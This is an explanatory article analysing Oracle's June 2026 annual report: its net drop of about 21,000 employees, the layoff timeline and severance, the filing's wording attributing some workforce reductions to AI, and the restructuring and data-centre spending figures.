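# Oracle's 21,000 job cuts and the role of AI: the June 2026 filing, the money and the dispute over the cause

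## What Oracle disclosed and how the jobs went

Oracle Corporation is a US technology company that sells databases and business software and rents out computing power over the internet. In its annual report, published on 22 June 2026, Oracle reported about 141,000 full-time employees, roughly 21,000 fewer than a year before, and said that its own use of artificial intelligence (AI) had reduced its workforce. But Oracle also spent tens of billions of dollars on data centres that year, and it restructures often enough that it warns investors about the disruption. There is therefore a dispute over how much of the fall in staff was due to AI.

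### The company

Larry Ellison founded Oracle in 1977, ran it until 2014 and, at 81, is still its executive chair and chief technology officer. Oracle's best-known product is a database, software that organizations such as banks and airlines use to store and retrieve their records. Oracle has also built or bought many programs for accounting, payroll, supply chains and similar work. Two of its units come up repeatedly in accounts of the layoffs. NetSuite sells business programs to small and medium-sized firms. Oracle Health sells record systems to hospitals and grew out of Cerner, a health-records company with a large presence in Kansas City that Oracle bought in 2022.

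Oracle's business has shifted quickly to the cloud, where customers install little or nothing and pay to use programs or machines that Oracle runs in data centres. According to Oracle's *Form 10-K* (2026), cloud services brought in 37% of revenue in the year to May 2024, 43% the year after and 51% in the year to May 2026. Multiplying out Oracle's percentages shows that finished cloud programs stayed at about 24% of total revenue throughout. Infrastructure, meaning computing, storage and networks for rent, rose from about 13% to about 27% and accounted for the whole gain in the cloud's share.

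AI companies are among the biggest renters, because training and running a large model takes enormous numbers of specialised chips. HRD's *Oracle cuts 21,000 jobs as AI reshapes tech workforce* (2026) notes that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Meta, the owner of Facebook, have signed major data-centre deals with Oracle.

Oracle also changed its leaders during the year of the cuts. In September 2025 Safra Catz, chief executive since 2014, became executive vice chair. Her successors as co-chief executives were Clay Magouyrk, who had run cloud infrastructure, and Mike Sicilia, who had run industry-specific software. Hilary Maxson joined from the French engineering group Schneider Electric as the new chief financial officer in April 2026, just after the largest round of dismissals.

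### The annual report and the headcount

The 21,000 figure comes from Oracle's Form 10-K, an annual report with audited accounts. Companies listed in the United States file it with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal stock market regulator. The shorter quarterly report is the 10-Q. Oracle's financial year runs from June to May, so "fiscal 2026" means 1 June 2025 to 31 May 2026, and a layoff in August 2025 falls in the same year's accounts as one in April 2026.

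In the "risk factors" of a 10-K, a company warns investors of things that could harm the business. In "management's discussion", its executives explain why the year's figures changed. A restructuring charge is the expense a company records for severance and other exit costs, sometimes before it pays the cash. Capital expenditure is cash spent on long-lived assets such as servers and data centres. The 2026 Restructuring Plan is the programme of job cuts that Oracle's management approved and later enlarged during fiscal 2026.

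Oracle reported "approximately 141,000 full-time employees" as of 31 May 2026, about 49,000 of them in the United States. That was 21,000, or 13%, fewer than the roughly 162,000 it had a year earlier. The drop left Oracle with slightly fewer employees than it had before it bought Cerner, as IANS's *Oracle cuts 21,000 jobs in a year, cites AI-driven workforce reductions* (2026) points out.

Both counts are round numbers. If Oracle rounds to the nearest thousand, the actual drop could be anywhere between 20,000 and 22,000. The counts also leave out contractors and part-time staff, so they don't show any changes in those groups.

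### Why 21,000 is not a count of layoffs

The 21,000 is the net change in Oracle's headcount between two year-end counts. Layoffs, resignations, retirements and the sale of a business along with its staff all reduce headcount, while hiring increases it. Some reporters nevertheless immediately presented the figure as a number of dismissals, including Moon (2026) in *Oracle laid off 21,000 employees over the past year*, written for the technology site Engadget.

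An invented firm makes the point. It starts the year with 1,000 employees and ends it with 870, a fall of 13%, the same proportion as at Oracle. Very different years could lie behind that result:

| | Staff at start | Laid off | Resigned or retired | Hired | Staff at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year A | 1,000 | 60 | 100 | 30 | 870 |
| Year B | 1,000 | 130 | 80 | 80 | 870 |
| Year C | 1,000 | 200 | 80 | 150 | 870 |

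In year A, the firm laid off fewer than half as many people as the net fall in headcount, and most of the fall came from not replacing people who left. In year C, it laid off many more people than the net fall and hired heavily at the same time, perhaps because it wanted different skills. The net change happens to equal the number of layoffs only in year B.

Oracle's 10-K gives its headcount at the start and end of the fiscal year, but not how many people joined or left in between. Oracle also reports that it filled 20% of its open non-entry-level positions from inside the company, which implies that it was still recruiting for many of the others from outside. If it hired anyone, more than 21,000 people must have left, and any staff it gained by buying companies would push that number higher still. The headcount figures don't show how many of those people Oracle forced out.

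### From August 2025 to March 2026

Oracle had begun cutting jobs well before the emails that made the news. In mid-August 2025 it notified Washington state that it was laying off 161 people in Seattle, according to the technology site GeekWire. These early cuts included staff in the fastest-growing part of Oracle. GeekWire, citing the trade outlet DatacenterDynamics, reported that they affected cloud infrastructure teams, data-centre technicians and technical project managers for AI and machine learning in the United States, Canada and India.

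Oracle made a second round of cuts in early September. GeekWire found another 101 job cuts in a Seattle notice, and Oracle engineers and salespeople posted on LinkedIn that they had lost their jobs. Oracle also cut jobs at the former Cerner in Kansas City, though HIT Consultant (2025), a health-technology site, noted that the company had given officials in Missouri and Kansas no numbers. ThePrint, an Indian news site, puts Oracle's worldwide layoffs in late 2025 at over 3,000.

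On 5 March 2026, Bloomberg reported that Oracle was planning a much larger round of job cuts. The Next Web (2026) credits Bloomberg with breaking the story, and heise online's *Oracle apparently starts layoff wave* (2026) says the discussion in early March was about thousands of jobs and the cost of AI data centres. Oracle told investors in a filing that month that its restructuring plan for the year could cost up to $2.1 billion, mostly for severance and related expenses, according to RTÉ's *Oracle begins layoffs affecting thousands, CNBC reports* (2026). The amount strongly suggested a large round, since a few hundred departures would cost far less.

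### The emails of 31 March

Oracle dismissed employees in the United States, India, Canada, Mexico and other countries on Tuesday 31 March 2026, in an early-morning email from "Oracle Leadership". The Next Web reported that the email arrived at about 6 a.m. local time, without prior warning from managers or human resources. According to IBTimes UK's *Oracle Layoffs* (2026), US staff received it at 6 a.m. Eastern and 3 a.m. Pacific time, which would mean that Oracle sent it to the whole country at once.

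Business Today (2026), an Indian magazine, printed the text of the dismissal letter. Oracle told recipients that it had eliminated their roles "as part of a broader organizational change" after considering its "current business needs", and that "today is your last working day." They would have to sign their termination paperwork to receive severance. The printed passage about the reasons for the decision does not mention AI. That is weak evidence about whether AI played a role, since dismissal letters are usually vague about causes.

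Oracle then cut off laid-off employees' access to its systems, immediately according to The Next Web and within hours according to IBTimes UK. In one account ThePrint published, an employee got no call and no word from his manager, only an email with a link to sign his termination letter. By the afternoon he had lost access to the chat system, then his email, then his laptop.

The news site heise online used LinkedIn posts by people who had lost their jobs to list the divisions involved: Oracle Health, sales, cloud, customer success (the staff who help existing clients use what they have bought) and NetSuite. These divisions make up a good deal of the company, but because the list depends on who posted, it doesn't show how the cuts were distributed among them.

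Oracle declined to comment on the first reports, RTÉ noted. After the annual report came out, Oracle told the BBC, in a statement that HRD reprinted, that it would keep balancing its resources and restructuring its development group as its cloud and AI businesses grew.

Events in April and May are harder to follow. Business Today wrote on 1 April that observers expected more cuts within weeks, and ThePrint describes layoffs "since late March" without separating one round from the next. Only further official notices in California and New York, and the departures of people told in March, can be dated firmly to those two months. Oracle continued after the fiscal year closed. Stanciuc (2026), in *Oracle told staff on Monday that Monday was their last working day*, reported a new round on 14 September. Chowdhury (2026), in *Oracle expands voluntary separation program for eligible US workers*,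 covered October's wider voluntary exit offer.

### The official notices

The best dated evidence comes from a US law, the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act. It requires larger employers to give workers and the state at least 60 days' notice before a mass layoff, and the notices are public. The table below combines figures from US WARN layoff notices' *Oracle America*, a database of state filings, with Oracle's letter to Missouri, which the database lacks, and RTÉ's figure for Washington state in March.

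| Date of notice | Place | Jobs | Employment ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | California | 289 | 13 October 2025 |
| August 2025 | Seattle | 161 | 13 October 2025 |
| September 2025 | California | 254 | 3 November 2025 |
| September 2025 | Seattle | 101 | 3 November 2025 |
| March 2026 | Kansas City, Missouri | 539 | 26 May to 1 June 2026 |
| March 2026 | Washington state | 491 | 1 June 2026 |
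| April 2026 | California | 702 | 1 June 2026 |
| April 2026 | Westchester, New York | 62 | 1 July 2026 |

(The database has 475 for Washington in March where RTÉ has 491. It also has nine stray jobs from October 2025.)

The Missouri letter is the most detailed of these. Oracle (2026) told the state that its Kansas City campus would stay open and that it expected the layoffs to be permanent, and attached a list of job titles. The list includes 85 software developers of various grades, 42 product managers, 36 systems analysts in the IT department and 21 junior telephone sales staff. It also includes consultants, testers, buyers and a few clinical terminologists, who specialize in the vocabulary of medical records. In Pleasanton, California, where Oracle cut 158 jobs, Pleasanton Weekly counted 92 software developers, managers and directors and 31 applications developers. Another 310 of the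 California jobs were in Redwood City, Oracle's former headquarters.

Oracle told staff by email that 31 March was their last working day, but told the states in its notices that their employment would end around 1 June. Both can be true because staff can stop working at once but remain employees until the notice period ends. The timetable is close to the legal minimum. Oracle began notifying people in Kansas City on 27 March, and the first of them left 60 days later. The New York departures fall 90 days after the notice, the longer period required by that state.

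The fall of 21,000 may not include all of the March layoffs. Everyone with an end date of 1 June or later was presumably still an employee on 31 May, the day of the count. This group includes about 1,250 people in Washington, California and New York, or up to 1,800 with Kansas City. Notice periods in other countries could add to the number. Oracle doesn't explain in its workforce statement how it treats staff serving out their notice. If it counted them as employees, their departures will show up in the next year's figures instead.

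Together, these notices cover about 2,600 jobs. Oracle's US staff fell by about 9,000, measured from The Register's pre-cut figure of 58,000, which Pixel Envy's *Oracle Laid Off (Tens of?) Thousands of People in March* reproduces. Part of the gap must be people who resigned or retired. Another part probably arises because the law counts job losses site by site, so an employer can dismiss people who work in small offices or from home without filing a notice that covers them. The notices are therefore good evidence of dates and job titles but not of the total number of jobs cut.

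### How many people lost their jobs

Oracle did not confirm the number of job cuts in March, and estimates in the press differed by a factor of three. IBTimes UK put the number at more than 10,000 in its headline, and Business Today reported around 12,000. The investment bank TD Cowen expected between 20,000 and 30,000. The Next Web described this as roughly 18% of the workforce, which fits only the top of that range (20,000 would be 12%). ThePrint later reported around 30,000 cuts since late March, about 12,000 of them in India. Since 12,000 appears as both the world total and the total for India, it's quite possible that someone confused the two.

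The 21,000 in the 10-K is a net change over twelve months, while the estimates are of layoffs in a few weeks of spring, so the filing does not confirm TD Cowen's lower figure. If Oracle laid off 3,000 people in late 2025, as ThePrint reports, and 12,000 in the spring, that leaves 6,000 of the fall to explain. Oracle could have shed that many by not replacing people who resigned or retired, which is plausible because 6,000 is under 4% of its staff.

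If the spring figure was 30,000, total layoffs would come to 33,000. For headcount to fall by only 21,000, Oracle would have had to hire 12,000 more people than left voluntarily, or still have counted many of those laid off as employees on 31 May. Either could have happened, and Oracle was certainly recruiting, but that is a lot to assume from press reports that don't name a source for their count. The filing is easiest to reconcile with a spring total between 10,000 and 20,000, though it doesn't rule out 30,000.

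### Severance and the workers' complaints

Oracle offered US staff four weeks of base salary for the first year of service and one more week for each further year, up to 26 weeks. Business Today (2026) took these terms from a Business Insider report. Someone with eight years at Oracle, about the average, would get 11 weeks' pay, and staff reach the limit at 23 years. Oracle counts service from the most recent date of hire, so people who left and came back get no credit for their earlier years.

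Senior employees may have lost more in stock than in salary. Technology companies pay part of their employees' wages in restricted stock units, which are shares that employees receive only on set future dates. The American Bazaar (2026), a US news site for Indian Americans, reported that under Oracle's severance rules, dismissed employees forfeit any units that have not yet reached their date. It also reported that equity makes up 30% to 50% of senior employees' total pay.

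A group of the dismissed US workers organised against these terms and posted the *Letter from Current and Former Oracle Employees of Oracle* (2026) on the campaign site Coworker.org. They asked for 16 weeks' pay plus two weeks for every year of service, which would give the employee with eight years 32 weeks instead of the 11 Oracle offered. They also asked Oracle to hand over shares due within six months of the dismissal and to pay for six months of health insurance. By their account, their coverage ended ten days after the layoff notice. For colleagues on H-1B visas, US work permits that depend on having an employer, they asked Oracle to extend active employment to at least 1 June. The group claimed more than 200 confirmed signatories and gave Oracle until 21 April to respond.

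Their most specific legal complaint concerns the 60-day rule. They allege that Oracle classified many employees as "remote", in some cases retroactively, and so left them out of the WARN notices and gave them only nine days' warning, while colleagues on the same teams got the full 60 days. If true, this would help explain why the official notices cover so few of the lost US jobs. Oracle's March notice in Washington state did, however, include people working from home. The letter is one side's demand in a negotiation, and no court is reported to have ruled on the allegation.

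## What the filing says about AI, and what it leaves out

Oracle gives AI as a reason for having fewer employees in the 10-K's risk factors and in a note to the audited accounts. In the management's discussion section, it doesn't mention AI as a reason for the restructuring. All three passages are short, and how much anyone can conclude from them depends on small differences in wording.

### The risk factor

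The widely reported sentence about AI appears in a risk factor about how restructurings can disrupt the business. Oracle first writes that under its existing restructuring plan it has made, "and will continue to make", adjustments to its workforce, for reasons any large company might give: management changes, product changes, performance issues, changes in strategy, acquisitions and "other internal and external considerations". It says it may also start new plans. Oracle then states, in a separate sentence, that the adoption and deployment of AI technologies across its operations "have resulted, and may continue to result, in reductions to our workforce."

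Oracle opens that sentence with "In addition", which sets AI apart from the restructuring plan. It doesn't say here that the AI reductions took place under the plan, or even that they were layoffs. A company also shrinks its workforce when a support engineer resigns and it uses a chatbot instead of hiring a replacement. In the next paragraph, Oracle says hiring freezes and slowdowns can lower productivity, so the drafters were at least aware of this way of shrinking. The sentence would be true whether a company had dismissed thousands of people because of AI or had only left some vacancies open.

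The phrase "across our operations" describes where Oracle uses AI, not where it cut jobs. It makes it fairly clear that Oracle means AI it uses in its own work, not the data centres it spends money on for AI customers. The sentence is therefore no evidence either way on whether that spending forced the cuts.

Oracle also presents AI as a reason to employ more people. In another risk factor, about its AI products, it says that its investments in AI have included "infrastructure and headcount", and elsewhere it says that it has become hard to recruit people with expertise in AI computing. So the 141,000 people Oracle employed in May 2026 include some it hired because of AI. Even a complete list of the jobs AI had removed would therefore overstate AI's net effect on headcount.

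### Note 7 and management's discussion

Note 7 to Oracle's accounts covers restructuring. Oracle says management approved, started and then "further supplemented" the 2026 Restructuring Plan to carry out "certain strategic measures" and to improve efficiency, "including through the adoption and integration of AI technologies across certain functions". The sentence ends with "and other operational activities".

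Unlike the risk factor, this passage connects AI to the programme of job cuts, but only as a statement of purpose. Oracle says it meant to become more efficient partly by adopting AI. That could be true if AI had already taken over the work of the people who left, or if Oracle cut first and hoped that AI would fill the gap. The word "including" means that AI was one of several means, but Oracle doesn't name the strategic measures or the other operational activities, so readers can't compare AI's role with theirs.

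Management's discussion has a different emphasis. There, Oracle says it adopted the plan to restructure and "further improve efficiencies in our operations", and that the majority of the plan's initiatives served "our continued emphasis in developing, marketing, selling and delivering our cloud-based offerings". Oracle does not say more precisely in these passages how much of the plan served any one purpose. It adds that investments in other "resources and geographies", and in its newer cloud infrastructure, used up some of the savings.

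This doesn't contradict Note 7. If Oracle shrank a team that writes cloud software because the remaining programmers had AI tools, that cut would count both as part of the cloud emphasis and as a use of AI. A majority of the initiatives also may not account for a majority of the job cuts, since one initiative might affect 50 people and another 5,000. Still, if AI had been the main reason for the plan, it would be odd for executives to leave it out of the passage that explains the plan to shareholders.

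One reason not to read too much into the omission is that some of the wording looks reused. Oracle gives the purpose of the 2026 plan and the earlier 2024 Restructuring Plan in a single sentence, and may have just added the new plan to an old explanation.

### What changed from the earlier filings

Oracle described the same plan differently when it began. In the first description, in its *Form 10-Q* (2025) for the quarter to 31 August 2025, published that September, Oracle said management had approved the plan "due to our acquisitions and certain other operational activities". Oracle repeated those words in its December 10-Q, and neither description mentions AI.

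| Filing | Oracle's stated reason for the 2026 plan | Is AI mentioned? |
|---|---|---|
| 10-Q, September 2025 | Efficiency, "due to our acquisitions" and other activities | No |
| 10-Q, December 2025 | The same | No |
| 10-K, June 2026, Note 7 | Strategic measures and efficiency, partly through AI | Yes |
| 10-K, June 2026, management's discussion | Efficiency, with most initiatives serving the cloud business | No |

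Between December and June, Oracle removed the acquisitions from the note and added AI. In another 10-Q, in March 2026, it raised the plan's maximum estimated cost from $1.6 billion to $2.1 billion, according to CRN's *Oracle Boosts Restructuring Budget To $2.1 Billion Amid AI Growth*. The AI wording therefore dates from March or June 2026, not from the launch of the plan.

It matters somewhat which of the two months it was, because the largest round of layoffs fell on 31 March. A reason given before job cuts is harder to dismiss as an afterthought than one given three months later. Either way, before that round Oracle had already attributed its smaller product development teams to AI that writes code, in the statement released with its March results.

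The change of wording also matters for interpreting the cuts of August and September 2025. By the end of November, Oracle had recorded $826 million of costs under the plan, about 46% of what it would record by May. During that time, it gave investors a reason for the plan that had nothing to do with AI. A sentence Oracle wrote months later is weak evidence that those early layoffs were AI layoffs.

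But the early wording is weak evidence too. Oracle uses the same phrase about acquisitions and other activities for its 2024 plan, so the September text may also have been copied. AI could have played some part in the decisions of summer 2025 even if nobody thought to update the standard sentence. The comparison does show that somebody at Oracle later decided the standard sentence was no longer adequate.

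The matching risk factor in Oracle's fiscal 2025 10-K, published in June 2025, has no sentence about AI reducing the workforce, so the one in the June 2026 filing is new. Companies revise these passages every year but often keep most of the text, so a new sentence usually has a particular cause. The natural explanation is that by June 2026 AI had begun to affect staffing in a way that Oracle's lawyers thought they should disclose. Some jobs may also have gone earlier, with the lawyers adding the disclosure only later.

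### Why "have resulted" is a low bar

Risk factors in a filing protect the company as much as they protect investors. Federal rules require large listed companies to describe the main risks of investing in their shares. If one of those risks materializes and the share price falls, the company can answer a lawsuit by pointing to the warning. The lists grow long because leaving out a risk can be expensive, while including one costs almost nothing. Oracle's list runs to some twenty pages and covers everything from coding errors to natural disasters. Including a risk doesn't mean the company considers it large.

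The phrase "have resulted" goes beyond a warning, however, because it makes a claim about the past that can be false. Under US securities law, investors can sue over a false or misleading statement of fact if it was important to them, the company knew or recklessly ignored the truth, and they lost money as a result. Oracle's chief executives and chief financial officer must also personally certify that the 10-K contains no untrue statement of a material fact. Oracle would probably not have written "have resulted" if nobody there could point to a single job lost because of AI.

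The filing's wording doesn't show how many jobs AI replaced. It would be true if Oracle had handed the work of 40 telephone support staff to a chatbot and made the rest of its cuts for other reasons, and it would also be true if AI had replaced 20,000 people.

Lawyers have a reason to prefer "have resulted" even when the number of jobs is small, because a company that describes something as a mere possibility after it has happened may mislead investors. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed shareholders to pursue such a case against Alphabet, Google's parent company, which had left its warnings about privacy failures unchanged after discovering one. If AI had led to even a modest number of job cuts at Oracle, "may result" on its own would have been the riskier wording. Oracle uses almost the same formula in the next paragraph, where it says that restructurings "have resulted, and may in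 the future result" in higher costs and lower productivity, so the phrase looks more like careful habit than an admission.

The risk factor is good evidence that some jobs at Oracle were lost to AI, but almost no evidence of whether there were dozens or thousands.

### What the safe harbour covers

The second half of the sentence, "may continue to result", is a forecast, and forecasts have more protection under US law. Congress created a "safe harbour" for forward-looking statements in 1995 because companies were reluctant to discuss the future if shareholders could sue whenever a prediction failed. It applies if a company labels a statement as forward-looking and gives meaningful warnings about what could make it wrong. Even without such warnings, shareholders who sue must prove that whoever made the forecast actually knew it was false or misleading. The safe harbour covers only private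 lawsuits, so the SEC can still bring its own case.

Near the front of the 10-K, Oracle classifies every statement "other than statements of historical fact" as forward-looking, and lists "may", "will" and "continues" among the words that signal one. By that definition, the safe harbour covers the "may continue" part of the AI sentence but not the "have resulted" part.

The safe harbour doesn't cover anything Note 7 says about the plan, including the estimated total cost, because the law excludes financial statements and the notes are part of them. That is a reason to take Note 7 a little more seriously than the risk factor. But its wording about AI is so general that it would be hard to disprove. Oracle would only have to show that it had adopted some AI in some functions with the aim of improving efficiency.

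The word "may" in a filing can also refer to something that will happen soon. In its fiscal 2025 10-K, filed on 18 June 2025, Oracle listed "the possibility" of further restructuring expenses from new plans among its forward-looking statements. Its management approved the 2026 Restructuring Plan that summer, by the end of August.

### What the auditor checks

Ernst & Young, Oracle's auditor since 2002, gave the accounts a clean opinion. The opinion covers the notes, including Note 7, but not the risk factors or management's discussion. An auditor reads those other parts of a 10-K mainly to check whether they conflict with the accounts. The descriptions of the plan in the two 2025 10-Qs were unaudited, as quarterly accounts normally are.

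Ernst & Young's audit does not confirm that AI made the cuts possible. The firm's report says it examined evidence for the amounts and disclosures "on a test basis", meaning that it checked samples. In a restructuring, auditors usually check whether management approved a plan, whether the company recorded the cost in the right period, whether the severance estimate is reasonable and whether the payments match the records. They might also compare the plan's stated purpose with the papers that management approved, but they don't test whether twelve people on a software team can use an AI tool to do the work that twenty did before.

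A mistaken explanation of why Oracle cut jobs wouldn't change any figure in the accounts, either, because severance costs the same whether a chatbot replaced the employee or Oracle discontinued the product. Auditors must report any important matter that required especially difficult judgement, and Ernst & Young named only Oracle's accounting for uncertain tax positions, not the restructuring.

Nobody audits management's discussion, but executives must use it to describe any trends they know of that are likely to affect future results. If AI were replacing enough people to change Oracle's costs permanently, investors would expect to read about it there. The missing explanation therefore counts against the view that AI was the main cause of the cuts, though only slightly, because there are signs that Oracle reused old text.

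### What Oracle left out

Oracle doesn't give a number, percentage or range for the jobs it cut because of AI, or even describe the number as "significant" or "limited". The 10-K lists the total headcount twelve pages before the risk factor, in a passage on the workforce that doesn't explain the fall.

The filing also doesn't say which work AI took over. "Certain functions" could mean programming, customer support, recruitment, accounting or anything else Oracle's staff do. Oracle sorts its remaining employees into six lines of business, including services (34,000) and research and development (43,000), but doesn't link AI reductions to any of them. The cost table in Note 7 doesn't show the link either, because it follows the company's business segments and puts a large share of the severance under "other". Oracle also doesn't identify the AI tools it adopted, or say whether they were its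 own products or another company's, or when its staff began to use them.

The filing's most serious gap is that it includes no measure of output. To show that AI took over work, a company has to show that the work still gets done. It could report how many support cases each engineer closes, how quickly a team finishes a new feature, or how many invoices the finance department handles per employee, before and after the tool arrived. Without such figures, a reader can't tell whether a team became more productive or is just doing less. In the risk factor, Oracle says that restructurings have reduced productivity and that hiring freezes can do the same.

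Oracle's 10-K reports that employees completed more than 4.2 million hours of training in fiscal 2026, looked at online courses about 2.6 million times a month, and returned more than 105,000 responses to the annual staff survey. It doesn't report how many jobs were cut because of AI. That number may not exist, because one decision to shrink a team can have several causes and managers don't always record them separately. Nobody outside Oracle can calculate it from the 10-K, so any article with a precise count of Oracle's AI layoffs must have taken it from somewhere else.

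### How the headlines went wrong

The Next Web's *Oracle cut 21,000 jobs this year* (2026) is the clearest example of overreading the filing. Its full headline adds that the SEC filing "explicitly blames AI", and a line below calls this "the most candid admission yet that AI is replacing jobs at scale". The article quotes the AI sentence accurately and correctly describes the 21,000 as a net reduction. But it omits the ordinary reasons Oracle lists just before that sentence, and "at scale" is the publication's own addition. Oracle names AI as a cause of some reductions but never ties it to the 21,000.

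The article rightly notes that Oracle's lawyers were willing to put in a securities filing what most chief executives only hint at on calls with investors. That makes the statement more believable, but the care lawyers take over filings is also why it claims no more than it does.

HRD's summary of its own report mentions "$1.8 billion in restructuring costs tied to AI adoption", which overstates the link. That sum covers the whole programme, including costs Oracle recorded while it was still attributing the plan to its acquisitions. TechSpot's headline, *Oracle cuts 21,000 jobs, admits AI is reducing its workforce*, is more accurate. Both of its claims are defensible if "cuts" means the net fall in headcount, but readers will probably assume the second explains the first.

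Moon was right that Oracle had cited AI "as one of the reasons", but did not describe the 21,000 accurately. An accurate headline would say that Oracle's workforce shrank by about 21,000 and that the company attributes an unstated part of its reductions to AI.

### What the warning commits Oracle to

The phrase "may continue to result" doesn't commit Oracle to more job cuts, and it gives no number, date or department. It would still be true if AI led to no further reductions. Oracle also says it accepts no obligation to update its forward-looking statements unless the law requires it, so it needn't otherwise announce a change in its expectations about AI and staffing. In practice, the wording makes it hard for shareholders to complain later that they weren't warned. It gives employees no right to notice or consultation.

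The filing's firmer signs of further cuts were in the passages that don't depend on AI. Oracle wrote that it "will continue" to adjust its workforce under the existing plan, and at the end of May it still expected to record up to about $300 million more in plan costs. Tom's Hardware's *Oracle plans more layoffs* later relayed a report that some teams faced double-digit percentage cuts, by which time Oracle had used most of the plan's budget.

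## The $1.84 billion restructuring charge and the $55.7 billion of capital spending

Oracle doesn't say how many jobs it cut because of AI, but it reports what the job cuts cost and how much it spent on buildings and equipment. In fiscal 2026 it recorded $1.84 billion of restructuring and other expenses and $55.7 billion of capital expenditure. These sums measure different things, and each is easy to misread. Although the second is about 30 times the first, that doesn't show that the job cuts hardly mattered to Oracle's finances.

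### What the $1.84 billion covers

The exact figure is $1,838 million. Restructuring, which is mainly severance, makes up $1,779 million of it. The other $59 million is in a line Oracle calls "other, net" and doesn't itemise. In fiscal 2025 the total was $374 million, of which $299 million was restructuring, so restructuring costs rose about sixfold in a year.

The 2026 Restructuring Plan accounts for all of the increase. Oracle recorded $1,804 million under that plan, but its restructuring total for the year was slightly lower because it also cut its cost estimates for older plans by $25 million. Note 7 to the accounts gives the plan's costs up to 31 May 2026. The figures here are in millions of dollars, and the last column is the expected total minus the amount recorded.

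| | Recorded | Paid in cash | Still owed | Expected in all | Not yet recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud and software | 659 | 439 | 219 | 786 | 127 |
| Hardware | 78 | 49 | 29 | 83 | 5 |
| Services | 307 | 157 | 149 | 399 | 92 |
| Other | 760 | 591 | 170 | 835 | 75 |
| Total | 1,804 | 1,236 | 567 | 2,103 | 299 |

(Small currency and rounding differences explain why some rows are out by a million.)

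The "Other" row is mostly severance for staff outside the three business segments. Oracle doesn't assign research and development to a segment, so the row probably includes severance for many of the software developers Oracle dismissed.

The $567 million is still owed mostly because Oracle records severance before it pays it. If someone was dismissed on 31 March but stayed on the payroll until 1 June, Oracle would probably have recorded their severance by the end of May but not yet paid it. Including its older plans, Oracle owed $653 million at the end of May, and it classed all but $72 million as due within a year.

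The charge doesn't include the shares that departing employees gave up. Oracle cancelled 12 million restricted stock awards in fiscal 2026, up from 7 million the year before. The 12 million awards were worth about $1.6 billion when Oracle granted them, nearly as much as the severance bill. Some must have belonged to people who resigned, but the rise fits the workers' complaint that they lost a lot of stock.

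### From $1.6 billion to $2.1 billion

Oracle had recorded $982 million in restructuring costs by the end of February, according to CRN, shortly before it raised the plan's maximum cost. The old maximum left a little over $600 million, but Oracle recorded another $822 million by the end of May. The spring layoffs would not have fitted into the old budget. Management had probably decided their rough size before it filed the new estimate, when most of the affected staff still knew nothing about them.

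CRN reported that services accounted for about 13% of the plan's costs up to February and "other" for about half. By the end of May, services had risen to 17% and "other" had fallen to 42%. Oracle's services business includes consultants and the teams that help customers use its products, so those groups seem to have made up a larger part of the later cuts than of the earlier ones.

### Why the cost per job is only a rough figure

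Dividing $1,804 million by 21,000 gives about $86,000 per job. This figure is unreliable, mainly because 21,000 is a net change, not the number of people who received severance. If Oracle laid off 15,000 people, the lower of the totals that press reports imply, the average was about $120,000. If it laid off 33,000, the average was about $55,000.

The charge and the headcount don't cover quite the same people, because Oracle had most likely recorded severance for some staff it still counted as employees on 31 May. The charge also includes some contract termination and other exit costs, which Oracle doesn't separate from severance in the table.

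Even the lowest of these averages is high compared with Oracle's US severance terms. An employee with eight years' service and an assumed salary of $150,000 would get 11 weeks' pay, or about $32,000. Pay during the notice period, longer-serving staff and more generous terms in parts of Europe could explain some of the difference, though lower salaries in India would reduce the average. The gap could also mean that Oracle laid off more people than the lower press estimates suggest, but we can't tell from an average across so many countries and lengths of service.

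### What the remaining $299 million implies

At the end of May, Oracle still had $299 million of the plan's expected cost to record, which happens to equal its entire restructuring cost in fiscal 2025. At $55,000 to $120,000 per person, that would pay for roughly 2,500 to 5,500 more layoffs. Services had the largest share of its own expected costs left to record, at 23%, compared with 9% for "other".

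The estimate indicates little beyond what Oracle was planning in June. It is a maximum, so Oracle may spend less, and some of the money may go to people it has already dismissed. Oracle first put the cost of the year's cuts at $1.64 billion, then added $164 million as its estimates changed. Further increases like this would use up the budget without any new layoffs.

The maximum doesn't limit the cuts, since Oracle has already raised it once. In its September results, Oracle (2026) reported another $94 million of restructuring and other expenses for June to August. If all of that belonged to the 2026 plan, about $205 million remained under the maximum when Oracle began the new round of layoffs on 14 September.

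### What the $55.7 billion bought

Oracle's capital expenditure was $55.663 billion in fiscal 2026, up 162% from $21.215 billion the year before. That is 83 cents for every dollar of revenue, compared with 37 cents in fiscal 2025. Oracle had been aiming for $50 billion, according to The Star's *Oracle's AI spending blows past estimates, raising worries over growing debt* (2026).

Oracle says the increase in capital spending was "primarily due to the expansion of our data centers". It doesn't break down the $55.7 billion total, which also covers items such as office buildings and furniture. The Next Web (2026) went further than Oracle, writing that the company spent the entire amount on data centres.

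The approximation is still a good one. Oracle's note on property and equipment shows that, before depreciation, the value of its land and furniture fell slightly over the year, while that of its computers, network gear and machinery almost doubled, from about $30 billion to about $60 billion. Another $40 billion, about a third of Oracle's property and equipment, was not yet earning anything. It was "construction in progress", mostly servers, networking equipment and building work that Oracle had yet to put into use at its data centres.

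### Free cash flow

Free cash flow is the cash a business has left from its operations after paying for its long-lived assets. For fiscal 2026, in millions of dollars:

31,977 (cash from operations) − 55,663 (capital expenditure) = −23,686

Oracle therefore spent about $23.7 billion more than its operations brought in. The year before, the shortfall was only $394 million. Axios' *Oracle's data center spending worries investors* (2026) describes the $23.7 billion as cash that Oracle "burned", which is fair as long as readers remember that Oracle bought equipment with it. Oracle covered the shortfall mainly by borrowing.

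Oracle still made a net profit of $17.1 billion. Accountants spread the cost of a server over the years the company expects to use it, as depreciation, instead of deducting it all from profit when the company buys it. Oracle expects most of its servers to last six years. Its depreciation was $7.6 billion in fiscal 2026, so most of the $55.7 billion has yet to reduce its profits.

Oracle paid $1,341 million in severance under all its restructuring plans in fiscal 2026. This reduced its cash from operations and made the shortfall worse before the job cuts could save much. Cash from operations also included $4.6 billion that customers paid in advance, largely so that Oracle could buy chips for them. Without those prepayments, free cash flow would have been about minus $28.3 billion.

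### What capital expenditure leaves out

Oracle rents many of the buildings that house its servers, and rent doesn't count as capital spending. At the end of May it had signed leases worth $260 billion that had not yet begun, almost all for data centres. They are due to start between June 2026 and fiscal 2029 and to run for 15 to 19 years. Oracle discloses them in Note 9, but they aren't on its balance sheet yet, because a company adds a lease to its debts only when it can use the property.

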